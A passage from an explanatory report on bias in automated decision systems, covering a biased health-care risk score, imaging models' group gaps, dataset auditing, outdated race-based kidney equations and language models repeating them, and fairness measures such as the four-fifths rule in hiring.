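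The bias appeared when the researchers compared the scores with health instead. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, including transport, work, distrust and the way doctors treat Black patients.

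Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. To estimate how many Black patients the software had missed, the researchers ran a simulation in which they repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information no software could have in advance, so 46.5% measures the bias rather than the result of a working fix.

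Retraining gave a smaller improvement. The researchers built new models in the same way on the same data and changed only the label:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

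Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health in each band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with costs, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer's replication makes the evidence unusually strong for a commercial product. But a count of diagnoses is still a proxy and can understate illness in people who rarely see a doctor.

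### What medical images show

In medical imaging, the early concern was that some groups rarely appeared in the training data. Developers trained many skin-disease classifiers mostly on pictures of light skin, and *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* notes that such models often perform worse on dark skin. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites a meta-analysis that found a gap of 0.07 in AUROC between the lighter and darker halves of the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

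In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested CheXzero, a model that learned from chest X-rays and the reports written about them. On 666 X-rays it matched or beat three radiologists overall, with an AUROC of 0.917 to 0.938 on three conditions, but how often it missed disease varied more between groups than it did for the radiologists. In a large collection from Boston, it wrongly called women, younger adults and Black patients healthy more often than others, and Black women more often still. In a Spanish collection, the rates of missed findings for women and men differed by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. Women account for 48% of the images in the Boston collection, which CheXzero's developers used to train it, so a shortage of images of women can't easily explain the gap between the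 sexes.

A newer study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the problem comes from the cut-off, the score above which a hospital treats an image as positive. If you add 0.1 to a model's score for every image in one group, the model still ranks that group's images in the same order, so its AUROC for the group doesn't change. But more of the group's healthy patients now score above the cut-off. The study compared both AUROC and false positive rates between groups in 133 models built on 13 public encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers. Of these models, 117 read chest X-rays. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the 117 showed a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. False positive rates did differ significantly, in 107 models at one hospital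 and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the finding. The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most missed disease. AUROC differed significantly between men and women in only one dataset.

This result seems to conflict with *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, which reports an average gap of 0.069 between racial groups across nine models tested on the same Boston collection. Part of that gap may be chance because, as Lotfinia and colleagues point out, the best group will beat the worst in any finite sample even if the model serves all groups equally well. But a nonsignificant result doesn't prove equality, and one of their two hospitals contributed only 515 Black test patients. Their tests within hospitals also covered only chest X-rays, so they don't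 overturn the findings on dark skin.

Hospitals that buy such products can rarely find out which fault they face. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products. Only 77 gave both the size of the demographic groups and the results for them, and only 8 did so for race or ethnicity. More recent studies were no more likely to report results by group. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that no product approved in Japan had published results by age, sex or ethnicity.

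### Checking a dataset step by step

STANDING Together, a project by Alderman and colleagues, offers the fullest guide for health data. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to its 29 recommendations, 18 for people who compile datasets and 11 for people who use them. The recommendations reflect expert agreement, and the project did not test whether datasets that follow them lead to fairer systems.

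Testers first compare the data with the population that the system will serve. They need both the share and the number of people in each group, because the share sets the group's weight in training and the number limits what the model can learn about it. Of the 5,000 test images that Lotfinia and colleagues took from two collections labelled by skin type, 689 (14%) show the two darkest types. That share might be enough for a hospital in Norway, but it would be a poor match for the patients of one in Nigeria. Testers should also count entries marked "unknown" or "other", and check whether some groups have more missing results than others.

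Text and pictures from the web rarely come with a record of who is in them. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024) propose asking who is in the data, what content it holds and how the two are associated. They tried this on C4, a huge collection of English web text that contains about 80 million male pronouns and just under 50 million female ones. The team could not count people who use "they" because it could not reliably tell the singular from the plural. Terms for old age appeared 110,000 times, often near words such as "dementia" and "degeneration". Simply adding more text about older people could therefore strengthen the stereotype.

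Testers should next check the labels. They should find out who or what produced each one and look for a second measure of the same thing, at least for a sample. They can then check whether people who have the same label but belong to different groups differ on the second measure. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they compared risk scores with blood tests.

Tracing the sources means recording which institutions, devices and dates the data came from. The dates also help show whether the data is outdated. A source can affect what a model learns even when it has nothing to do with the patient's condition. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin images from two clinics, one of which treated many more patients at high risk of cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate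 rulers with cancer and then do badly on smartphone pictures, which would harm patients who have no specialist clinic nearby.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built a tool, G-AUDIT, to search for such shortcuts before training. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain that it gives each recorded attribute two scores:

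- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label. For an attribute *A* and label *Y*, it is the mutual information *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*A*), the drop in uncertainty about *Y* once you know *A*, with an adjustment for chance.
- Detectability is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image, text or table. The tool trains a separate model to guess the attribute and measures how much its guesses reveal. For images, it does this separately among malignant and benign lesions, so that the disease itself can't give the attribute away.

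An attribute that scores high on both utility and detectability is a possible shortcut, and a specialist must decide whether it is a flaw or a legitimate medical clue. In a public collection of 25,331 skin images, the year and the image's height and width had the highest combined scores, probably because they reveal the camera or the clinic. When the researchers planted an artificial marker of similar utility and reversed its meaning at test time, AUROC fell by about 0.2 in the worst case. *Data AUDIT* (2023) describes an earlier version of the tool, which reliably found nearly invisible artefacts that researchers had planted in images.

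Skin colour had a utility of 0.000 in the same collection, which means only that it did not help to predict which lesions were malignant. The score doesn't show that a model trained on these images will work equally well on all skin. A dataset with almost no dark-skinned patients would tend to get a low score too, because an attribute that hardly varies can't predict much. G-AUDIT is useful for tracing sources, but it can't replace the headcount, partly because it covers only the attributes that someone recorded. Drenkow and colleagues left out skin images with missing attributes, and in their intensive-care data they merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 people, such as Guatemalan and Honduran patients.

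Shortcuts and group differences can also overlap. Drenkow and colleagues found that in one set of medical notes, clinical specialty was a stronger potential shortcut than race for two of three tasks. But about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat racial groups differently.

The final step is to document the gaps. Alderman and colleagues ask compilers to name the missing groups and explain why they are missing, flag labels at high risk of bias, and list uses for which the data is unsuitable. They suggest treating missing documentation as a limitation in itself. Díaz and colleagues list possible responses, from adding, removing or tagging data to not using the dataset at all. Each response has side effects. For example, they found that filtering sexual content out of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, might remove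 nearly half the instances of some terms for queer identities.

### When more data helps

Collecting more data works best when a group is rare and its records and labels are accurate, though each additional example helps less. On the curve above, increasing group B's examples from 1,000 to 4,000 would halve the part of its error that data can remove, lowering its error rate from 8.2% to 6.6%. Group B would need 90,000 examples to match group A.

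Some remedies are cheaper than collecting more data from group B but are not equivalent to it. A developer could balance the dataset by discarding all but 1,000 of group A's examples. Both groups would then have an error rate of 8.2%, which would close the gap but help no one in group B. Giving group B's examples more weight can help if training had improved accuracy for group A at group B's expense, but it adds no new information.

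Synthetic data has had moderate success. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, researchers first trained models on computer-generated chest X-rays. They then measured the gap between the worst-served and best-served groups in how often each model wrongly called patients healthy. Across groups defined by both sex and race, this gap fell from 0.260 to 0.210 in the Boston collection and from 0.123 to 0.099 in one from Stanford. Overall accuracy also improved, so the gap did not narrow just because results got worse for the best-served groups, but about four-fifths of it remained. Alderman and colleagues warn that synthetic data can introduce biases of its own. A generator trained on few real images of a group may also produce images that add little information about that group.

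Adding or balancing data can also leave a gap between groups unchanged. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 further encoders, some of them on racially balanced X-rays, and the models built on them still had similar ranking performance across groups but different false-alarm rates. They recommend examining each group's threshold before retraining, but they did not test a remedy. They balanced only the encoders' training data, so balancing at a later stage might still help. Extra data is even less promising when the label is a proxy. The care-management software was biased across 3.7 million patients, and data on another million would only have made its cost predictions more precise.

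Testers still need data from enough people in each group to measure a gap, even if training on that data wouldn't help close it. But a test set can be much smaller than a training set, so fewer people need to contribute, which matters when people have reasons not to.

### Reasons to refuse

Privacy is a particular problem for small groups, because a rare combination of traits can identify someone even without a name. Alderman and colleagues give the example that revealing a person's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution in some countries. They recommend publishing totals instead of individual records when identification is a risk. Totals can show that a group is missing, but they are not enough to calculate the system's error rate for that group.

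Better accuracy can threaten a community. People whom the police already watch closely may not want to donate photographs that would make face recognition work better on them. Collecting more records can also reinforce a bad label. Obermeyer and colleagues observe that policing algorithms predict measured crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch each group. If officers patrol one district twice as often as others, more arrest records from that district will not help measure crime elsewhere.

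Data about Indigenous peoples also raises the question of who has the authority to consent. Data sovereignty is the principle that a community should be able to manage, use and protect data about its people. One set of principles for applying it covers ownership, control, access and possession, and another covers collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Under these principles, consent from 1,000 individuals may not be enough if the community's institutions object. Alderman and colleagues ask dataset compilers to document how they respected the principles where they apply.

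People in a community that refuses to share its health data are less likely to benefit from the tools that others build with such data. A developer can make sharing less risky by asking for a small test set instead of a large training set, leaving the records under the community's control, and agreeing in advance on what the data may be used for. If the community still refuses, the developer should state that nobody has tested the system on that group, and a clinic that uses the system should offer those patients another way to get care.

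## Checking whether the training data is out of date

A group can be well represented in a dataset and still get poor results because the data is out of date. Testers can check for this before release, but the usual test won't find it.

### How data ages

Let *x* stand for what a system knows about a person, such as age and blood results, and *y* for the outcome it predicts. Records from year *t* follow a distribution that splits into two factors:

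*P*ₜ(*x*, *y*) = *P*ₜ(*x*) *P*ₜ(*y* | *x*)

*P*ₜ(*x*) describes the population, and *P*ₜ(*y* | *x*) gives the chance of each outcome for people with the same features. Either can change. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that women's share of surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, which is a change in *P*ₜ(*x*). A new drug that makes an infection less deadly changes *P*ₜ(*y* | *x*).

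A new definition of the outcome also changes *P*ₜ(*y* | *x*). If doctors lower the threshold for high blood pressure, some readings that used to count as normal now lead to a diagnosis, although nobody's health has changed. Developers should treat redefinitions separately from changes such as a new drug. They can often relabel old records to match a new definition, but they can't work out how past patients would have responded to a drug that didn't exist yet.

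Developers usually train a model on a random part of their records and test it on the rest, called the held-out set, so both parts come from the same years. If the records date from 2019, even a large held-out set only estimates the error rate on 2019 cases, but a hospital that installs the system in 2026 needs the error rate on 2026 cases. If a definition has changed since 2019, the answers in the held-out set still follow the old one, so a model scores well by reproducing it.

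Newer test data may not help if testers look only at the average error rate. Suppose a system's error rate is 10% for all patients, then rises to 25% for a group that makes up 2% of them. The average rises by only 0.3 percentage points, less than the roughly 0.7 points it typically varies by chance in a test on 2,000 patients.

### An equation that treated Black patients differently

Kidney medicine has a well-documented case of a changed definition. Doctors usually estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood, using an equation that includes age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. In the United States, an estimate of 20 or less qualifies a patient to start building up waiting time for a transplant.

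Testers are most concerned about a 2009 equation that multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* traces this factor to studies in which Black participants had more creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The factor raised values between about 17.3 and 20 above the threshold. For example, 18 became 18 × 1.159 = 20.9.

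In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended removing race. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, recount that the US transplant network then made a new equation mandatory from July 2022. Researchers had refitted the whole equation instead of just deleting the factor. For a man whose creatinine *C* is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the two versions are:

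- 2009: 141 × 0.993^age ÷ (*C*/0.9)^1.209, multiplied by 1.159 if he is Black
- 2021: 142 × 0.9938^age ÷ (*C*/0.9)^1.200

The 2009 version appears in *Determination of the best method to estimate glomerular filtration rate*, a study of patients with sickle cell disease. A 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 gets these results:

| Equation | Estimate | At or below 20? |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, man recorded as Black | 20.8 | No |
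| 2009, any other man | 17.9 | Yes |
| 2021, any man | 19.1 | Yes |

Dividing an old estimate for a Black patient by 1.159 therefore doesn't give the current one. The new equation also raised estimates for many other patients. A White man of 55 with an old estimate of 19 now gets about 20.2 and no longer qualifies.

A model trained on older records can inherit the factor in several ways. If it uses the kidney estimate as an input, the Black man in the table will suddenly look sicker when his hospital changes equations, because his estimate drops by 8% while his kidneys stay the same. If the model predicts kidney disease, its labels are out of date. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculates that removing the factor raises the share of Black adults classed as having the disease from 5.8% to 10.4%. Under the old labels, 44% of that larger group counted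 as healthy. (The refitted equation gives slightly higher estimates, so the actual change is smaller.)

The factor also affected when patients got care. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Black patients reached the threshold a median of 1.9 years earlier when the factor was left out. A model that learns from past referrals could therefore learn to refer Black patients late. Recalculating the kidney estimates wouldn't fix this, because the referral dates in the records would stay the same.

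### Repairing old records

Developers can correct the estimates if they still have the creatinine results. *MERWACS*, a tool for finding people who should have a kidney test, uses US survey data spanning 30 years. Its developers first adjusted the older creatinine values to a common standard. They then calculated kidney function with three equations and built a separate model for each, which shows how much the results depend on the equation.

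Missing laboratory results have limited the attempt by the transplant network (OPTN) to repair its waiting list. Under OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), which updated a policy that began in 2023, kidney programmes must apply for extra waiting time for Black candidates whose eGFR the factor had kept above 20. Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 such candidates at a Chicago hospital. Of these, 109 regained an average of 2.7 years, but 104 got nothing because the hospital couldn't find suitable old laboratory results. Nationally, more than 21,000 candidates had regained time by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026).

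Researchers still dispute whether the factor made estimates less accurate. The study that found the 1.9-year delay also found that, near the transplant threshold, estimates with the factor were higher than measured kidney function. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* attributes that kind of finding to how researchers grouped the patients. If you select people because their measured value is low, you include some whose measurement came out low by chance, so their estimates look too high. The analysis found the same apparent overestimate in non-Black patients. When its researchers grouped people by estimated function instead, they found no bias with the factor and concluded that simply deleting it would introduce bias.

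This is a good objection, and it supports refitting the equation rather than deleting the factor. *New creatinine- and cystatin C-based equations to estimate GFR* (2021) found that adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made race-free equations more accurate and reduced the differences between Black and other participants. But the old records still aren't safe to train on. Transplant programmes now use the new equation, so a model trained on results from the old one will receive numbers with a different meaning.

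A lower GFR estimate can get a patient listed for a transplant sooner, but *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a concern that it could also lead doctors to give Black patients too little chemotherapy. Testers therefore need to check each use of a corrected value separately.

### Language models and withdrawn medical rules

A withdrawn rule can survive for decades in textbooks and web pages, which language models learn from. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues put nine questions to ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Claude, five times each. Some questions were about how to calculate kidney function or lung capacity, and others were about false beliefs, such as the belief that Black and White people have different skin thickness. Two doctors reviewed each answer. All four models sometimes gave discredited race-based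 answers.

Some of the models' failures depended on how the question was worded. The models gave race-based kidney equations whether or not the question mentioned race, but gave race-based answers about lung capacity only when it did. They also gave different answers when asked the same question again. If a model gives a withdrawn rule in 20% of its answers, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of missing the fault, and one who asks five times has a 33% chance. The tester would have to ask 14 times to bring that chance below 5%.

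Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 did somewhat better on the same nine questions. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* reports that the model's answers on lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race were sound, but that some of the earlier faults remained.

A newer study, *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), measured how large the error is. It asked three models to estimate the kidney function of 20,000 invented patients from age, sex, creatinine and race, then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 one to the answers. The implied factor for Black patients was 1.153 for GPT-4, 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Applied to a value of 18, these factors give 20.8, 22.1 and 18.1.

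GPT-4 and Claude also averaged well above the results of either official equation, so they weren't simply applying the 2009 formula. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may do better. The method is still useful because a developer can repeat it on every new model and compare the factors.

Models also give superseded medical advice on matters that don't involve race. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about points on which a medical body had changed its guideline. Each question offered the current advice, the superseded advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the superseded advice 15% of the time, even though the questions specified the year of the guideline. A small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, chose the superseded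 advice 27% of the time.

Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the date when a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training text. Buyers therefore can't assume that a model's answers reflect every rule published before its official cut-off date. Search tools didn't reliably solve the problem. One raised GPT-5's accuracy on current advice by 5.6 points, and another lowered it by about 3. In one failure, the model retrieved the right guideline along with conflicting documents.

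The study doesn't break results down by patient group, so it can't show who would suffer most from outdated advice. There seem to be no comparable tests for benefit rules or outdated names for groups. An agency could write its own test from its record of rule changes, with the current answer and the old one for each change.

### How surgical models aged

Davis and colleagues tracked how different groups of patients are affected as models age. They trained three models on surgical records from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They then tested the models on about 1.57 million operations from 2014 to 2023, quarter by quarter, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

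The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. The models had started out more accurate for women, although the readmission and pneumonia models had caught a smaller share of women's complications than of men's. The readmission model got worse overall, but its racial gap stayed about the same.

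A gap between groups can also narrow because the model gets worse for the group it had served better. In the pneumonia model, calibration (how well predicted risks match actual complication rates) worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap narrowed without any benefit to women. Testers should therefore report each group's results over time as well as the gap.

The researchers also tried a program that automatically adjusted the model's predicted risks to fit recent outcomes whenever calibration worsened for patients as a whole. These updates brought the sex gap in accuracy for readmission back to near its original size but didn't close the racial gap for pneumonia. They also improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women. Men accounted for 91% of operations, so updates based on all patients' results mainly reflected men's results.

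Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. It tested many trends at once and doesn't establish why each gap changed, but it is still strong evidence that a fair result at release may not last.

### Testing on later years

Testers should start by finding the date of every record and the version of any equation, guideline or form behind its values, because organisations adopt new rules at different times. The Chicago hospital dropped the race-based kidney equation in November 2021, eight months before the transplant network required it. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that US health systems have adopted the race-free replacement unevenly. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of pharmacy organisations were still calling for race-free estimates in decisions about medication. A record from 2023 could therefore contain a result from either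 equation.

The next step is to list the rules that have changed. For each rule, the list should give the old and new versions, the date each source switched, the groups affected and whether anyone can recalculate the old values. Staff who apply the rules are the best people to draft it. The list will be long in medicine, since KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties moving away from race-based tools.

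The main test is a time split. The tester trains a model on data from earlier years, say 2016 to 2021, and tests it separately on data from 2022, 2023 and 2024. The baseline is the model's performance on held-out data from 2016 to 2021. For each group, the difference between the baseline and the result for a later year estimates how much worse the model performs because its training data is out of date.

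Further checks help explain a difference. If a group's share of the records or its typical features have changed, the population has changed. If people with the same features now have different outcomes, either the relation between features and outcomes or the definition of the outcome has changed. The tester can score the later records under both the old and new definitions to see how much of the error comes from the change in definition.

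A time split can't detect changes that happen after the last record. Developers also usually train the final model on every available year, which leaves no later data to test it on. Repeating the split with several cut-off years gives a reasonable estimate of how quickly such a model's performance will decline.

Small groups limit how finely testers can break down the results. The veterans' data includes 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients over 39 quarters, or about 290 a quarter. If 2.3% of these patients developed pneumonia, as patients did overall, that is about 7 cases a quarter, and missing one more case would raise the miss rate by 14 percentage points. Davis and colleagues limited their racial comparison to Black and White patients for this reason. Testers can pool several years of data for a small group, but they will take longer to notice a change.

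### Setting a retirement date

A time split also shows how long a dataset is likely to remain usable. Suppose each group's error rate starts at 8%, and the developer won't accept more than 12% for any group:

| Patients | Yearly rise in error rate | Time until it reaches 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (90%) | 0.3 points | 13.3 years |
| Group B (10%) | 1.5 points | 2.7 years |
| Everyone | 0.42 points | 9.5 years |

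A date based on the average would come almost seven years too late for group B. The developer might instead schedule a review after two years and retire the dataset after two and a half unless the review justifies keeping it. Data rarely ages this steadily, so a change to any listed rule or a warning from monitoring after release should also prompt an immediate review. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* treats the question of when a change in fairness should make a hospital pause a tool as unresolved, which is a reason to agree on the conditions in advance.

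Retiring a dataset should mean that developers stop training on it and stop citing it as evidence that a system works, but not necessarily that they delete it. The Chicago candidates who regained waiting time could do so only because someone had kept their old results.

### The costs of retraining on recent data

Dropping old records to keep training data current can hurt small groups. In the learning curve used earlier for training data, a group's error rate is 5% + 1/√*n* for *n* examples. Suppose the data covers ten years, with 90,000 examples from group A and 1,000 from group B spread evenly over that time. Keeping only the last two years leaves 18,000 examples from group A and 200 from group B. Group A's error rate rises from 5.3% to 5.7%, and group B's from 8.2% to 12.1%.

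Discarding the old records therefore helps group A if the records' age was adding more than about 0.4 points to the group's error rate, but helps group B only if their age was adding more than 3.9 points. A developer who chooses the cut-off year using the average error rate will tend to choose the one that suits group A.

Recent records can also be misleading if the system influenced the outcomes they record. Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whom a model rates as likely to get pneumonia, and the care works. The new records will show those patients staying well. A model retrained on these records may rate similar patients as low-risk, and the hospital may then not give them the extra care that kept the earlier patients well.

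A more careful approach is to recalculate old values where the original measurements still exist and remove records that nobody can repair. Recent records then get more weight, but older ones are kept for groups with few examples. The developer should then compare the old and new models on the latest year's data for each group.

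## Measuring results group by group

Faults in the training data suggest that a system may work badly for a group. Testers check this by comparing the system's results for each group, either in trials before release or in records of its use. They can choose from several measures, and the same system can look fair on one and unfair on another.

### Measures for different decisions

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. If an employer's software recommends 300 of 1,000 women, their selection rate is 30%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If the software recommends 40% of men, women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75.

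Neither measure depends on whether the decisions were right. Testers who have a trustworthy record of the truth can also count errors. Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag claims that may be incorrect, and holds up payment while staff check them:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of correct claims that the software flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of incorrect claims that it misses. The rest are the true positive rate (TPR), the share that it catches.
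- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged claims that really are incorrect.

The FPR and the PPV are easy to confuse because both depend on the number of correct claims flagged. If the office receives 1,000 correct claims and 50 incorrect ones, and the software flags 50 of the correct claims and 40 of the incorrect ones, the FPR is 5% (50 of 1,000). But only 40 of the 90 flagged claims are incorrect, so the PPV is 44%.

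Some systems give a score instead of a yes or no. A score is calibrated for a group if about 20% of the members who get a score of 20% turn out to have the outcome, and the same holds for every other score. Testers check this by sorting the group's members into bands of similar scores and comparing the average score in each band with the share who had the outcome. The check is only rough when a band contains few people. Among 50 people with a true risk of 20%, chance could easily produce anything from 5 to 15 cases. A calibrated score is not necessarily useful. A model that gave every patient in group B the group's average risk would be perfectly calibrated for group B, but couldn't tell the group's sick members from its healthy ones.

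| Measure | Decisions it suits | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate and impact ratio | Hiring, admissions | Nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done |
| False positive rate | Fraud checks, police stops | People who did nothing wrong bear the cost |
| False negative rate | Disease screening, sorting urgent calls | People who need help go without it |
| Calibration | Estimates of surgical risk | Doctors and patients read the score as a probability |

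An employer can collect some of the missing information about rejected applicants, though doing so has drawbacks. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), the economist Sarah Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the software and see how they do. The employer could then compare their results with their scores to estimate the software's error rates for each group. The estimate is reliable only if the employer has a sound way of judging who did well. The care-management software, for example, looked fair when measured by cost and unfair when measured by illness.

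### Telling a gap from chance

US regulators have long treated an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a warning sign. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies "generally" regard such a ratio as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a selection procedure puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. They may make an exception if the ratio is based on small numbers and could easily be due to chance. They can also find adverse impact at a higher ratio if the difference between groups is both statistically and practically significant.

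The exception for small numbers matters because chance alone can trigger the rule. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) ran simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* and found that the rule often gave false alarms when the groups did not differ. If two groups of 40 applicants each have a true selection rate of 50%, one group's rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about three times in ten.

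Testers therefore combine the ratio with a two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*q*(1 − *q*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the higher and lower selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in those two groups, and *q* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the true rates are equal, *z* falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, so testers conventionally call a gap statistically significant when *z* reaches 1.96.

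Suppose an employer selects 20 of 40 applicants from group A and 14 of 40 from group B. The rates are 50% and 35%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70. The overall rate *q* is 34/80 = 0.425, so

*z* = 0.15 ÷ √(0.425 × 0.575 × 0.05) = 0.15 ÷ 0.1105 ≈ 1.36

The ratio is well below 0.8, but the gap is not statistically significant. It would be significant at the same rates with about 84 applicants in each group. The result is a reason to collect more data, and the employer can't conclude from it that group B is getting equal treatment. If the true rates were 50% and 35%, a test with 40 people in each group would find a significant gap only about a quarter of the time.

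Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 48% give a *z* of 2.8, although the ratio is 0.96. A tester who looked only at significance would flag a difference that may matter little. It therefore makes sense to require both a low ratio and a significant gap.

The four-fifths rule may not survive as official US guidance. It is part of guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that these guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind them in January 2027, but applicants could still sue under the Civil Rights Act. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the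 four-fifths rule* reports that the commissioners voted 2 to 1 to rescind them on 8 December 2026.

The Justice Department's objection is somewhat persuasive against using the ratio as a target, because an employer could raise a low ratio by selecting people based on race. It is much less persuasive against using the ratio to decide which software to investigate. A low ratio doesn't show why a gap exists or whether the employer has a good reason for the procedure that causes it.

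### How pooling hides a gap

Testers also have to decide which decisions to count together. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With 1,000 applicants from each group for each job, the figures might be:

| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
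|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50% | 70% | 0.71 (against group A) |
| Finance | 50% | 30% | 0.60 (against group B) |
| Both jobs together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The offer rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule, with a *z* of about 9, yet the two groups' rates are exactly equal when the jobs are pooled. The extra warehouse offers don't help someone in group B who wants to work in finance.

Pooling results can also hide a gap when no opposite gap cancels it. Suppose software screens for ten jobs that attract equal numbers of applicants. For nine of them it selects 58% of both groups, and for the tenth it selects 58% of group A and 29% of group B. Group B's pooled rate is 55.1%, a ratio of 0.95 to group A's 58%, although its members are only half as likely to be selected for the tenth job.

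Pooling can also reveal a gap. If ten small employers each select 20 of 40 applicants from group A and 14 of 40 from group B, no single employer's result is statistically significant. Together they select 200 of 400 and 140 of 400, and the gap is significant (*z* = 4.3). Testers should therefore start with the decision an applicant faces, usually one job at one employer. They can then pool jobs that use the same model and are too small to test alone, and report both sets of results.

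### The pymetrics study

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested for this kind of masking with records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

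Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning. To build a model for a client, pymetrics took the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role and trained the model to tell those employees apart from random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the company recommended those who scored above 0.5. The researchers couldn't see what employers did next, but they treated everyone else as rejected, since positions attracted an average of 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read.

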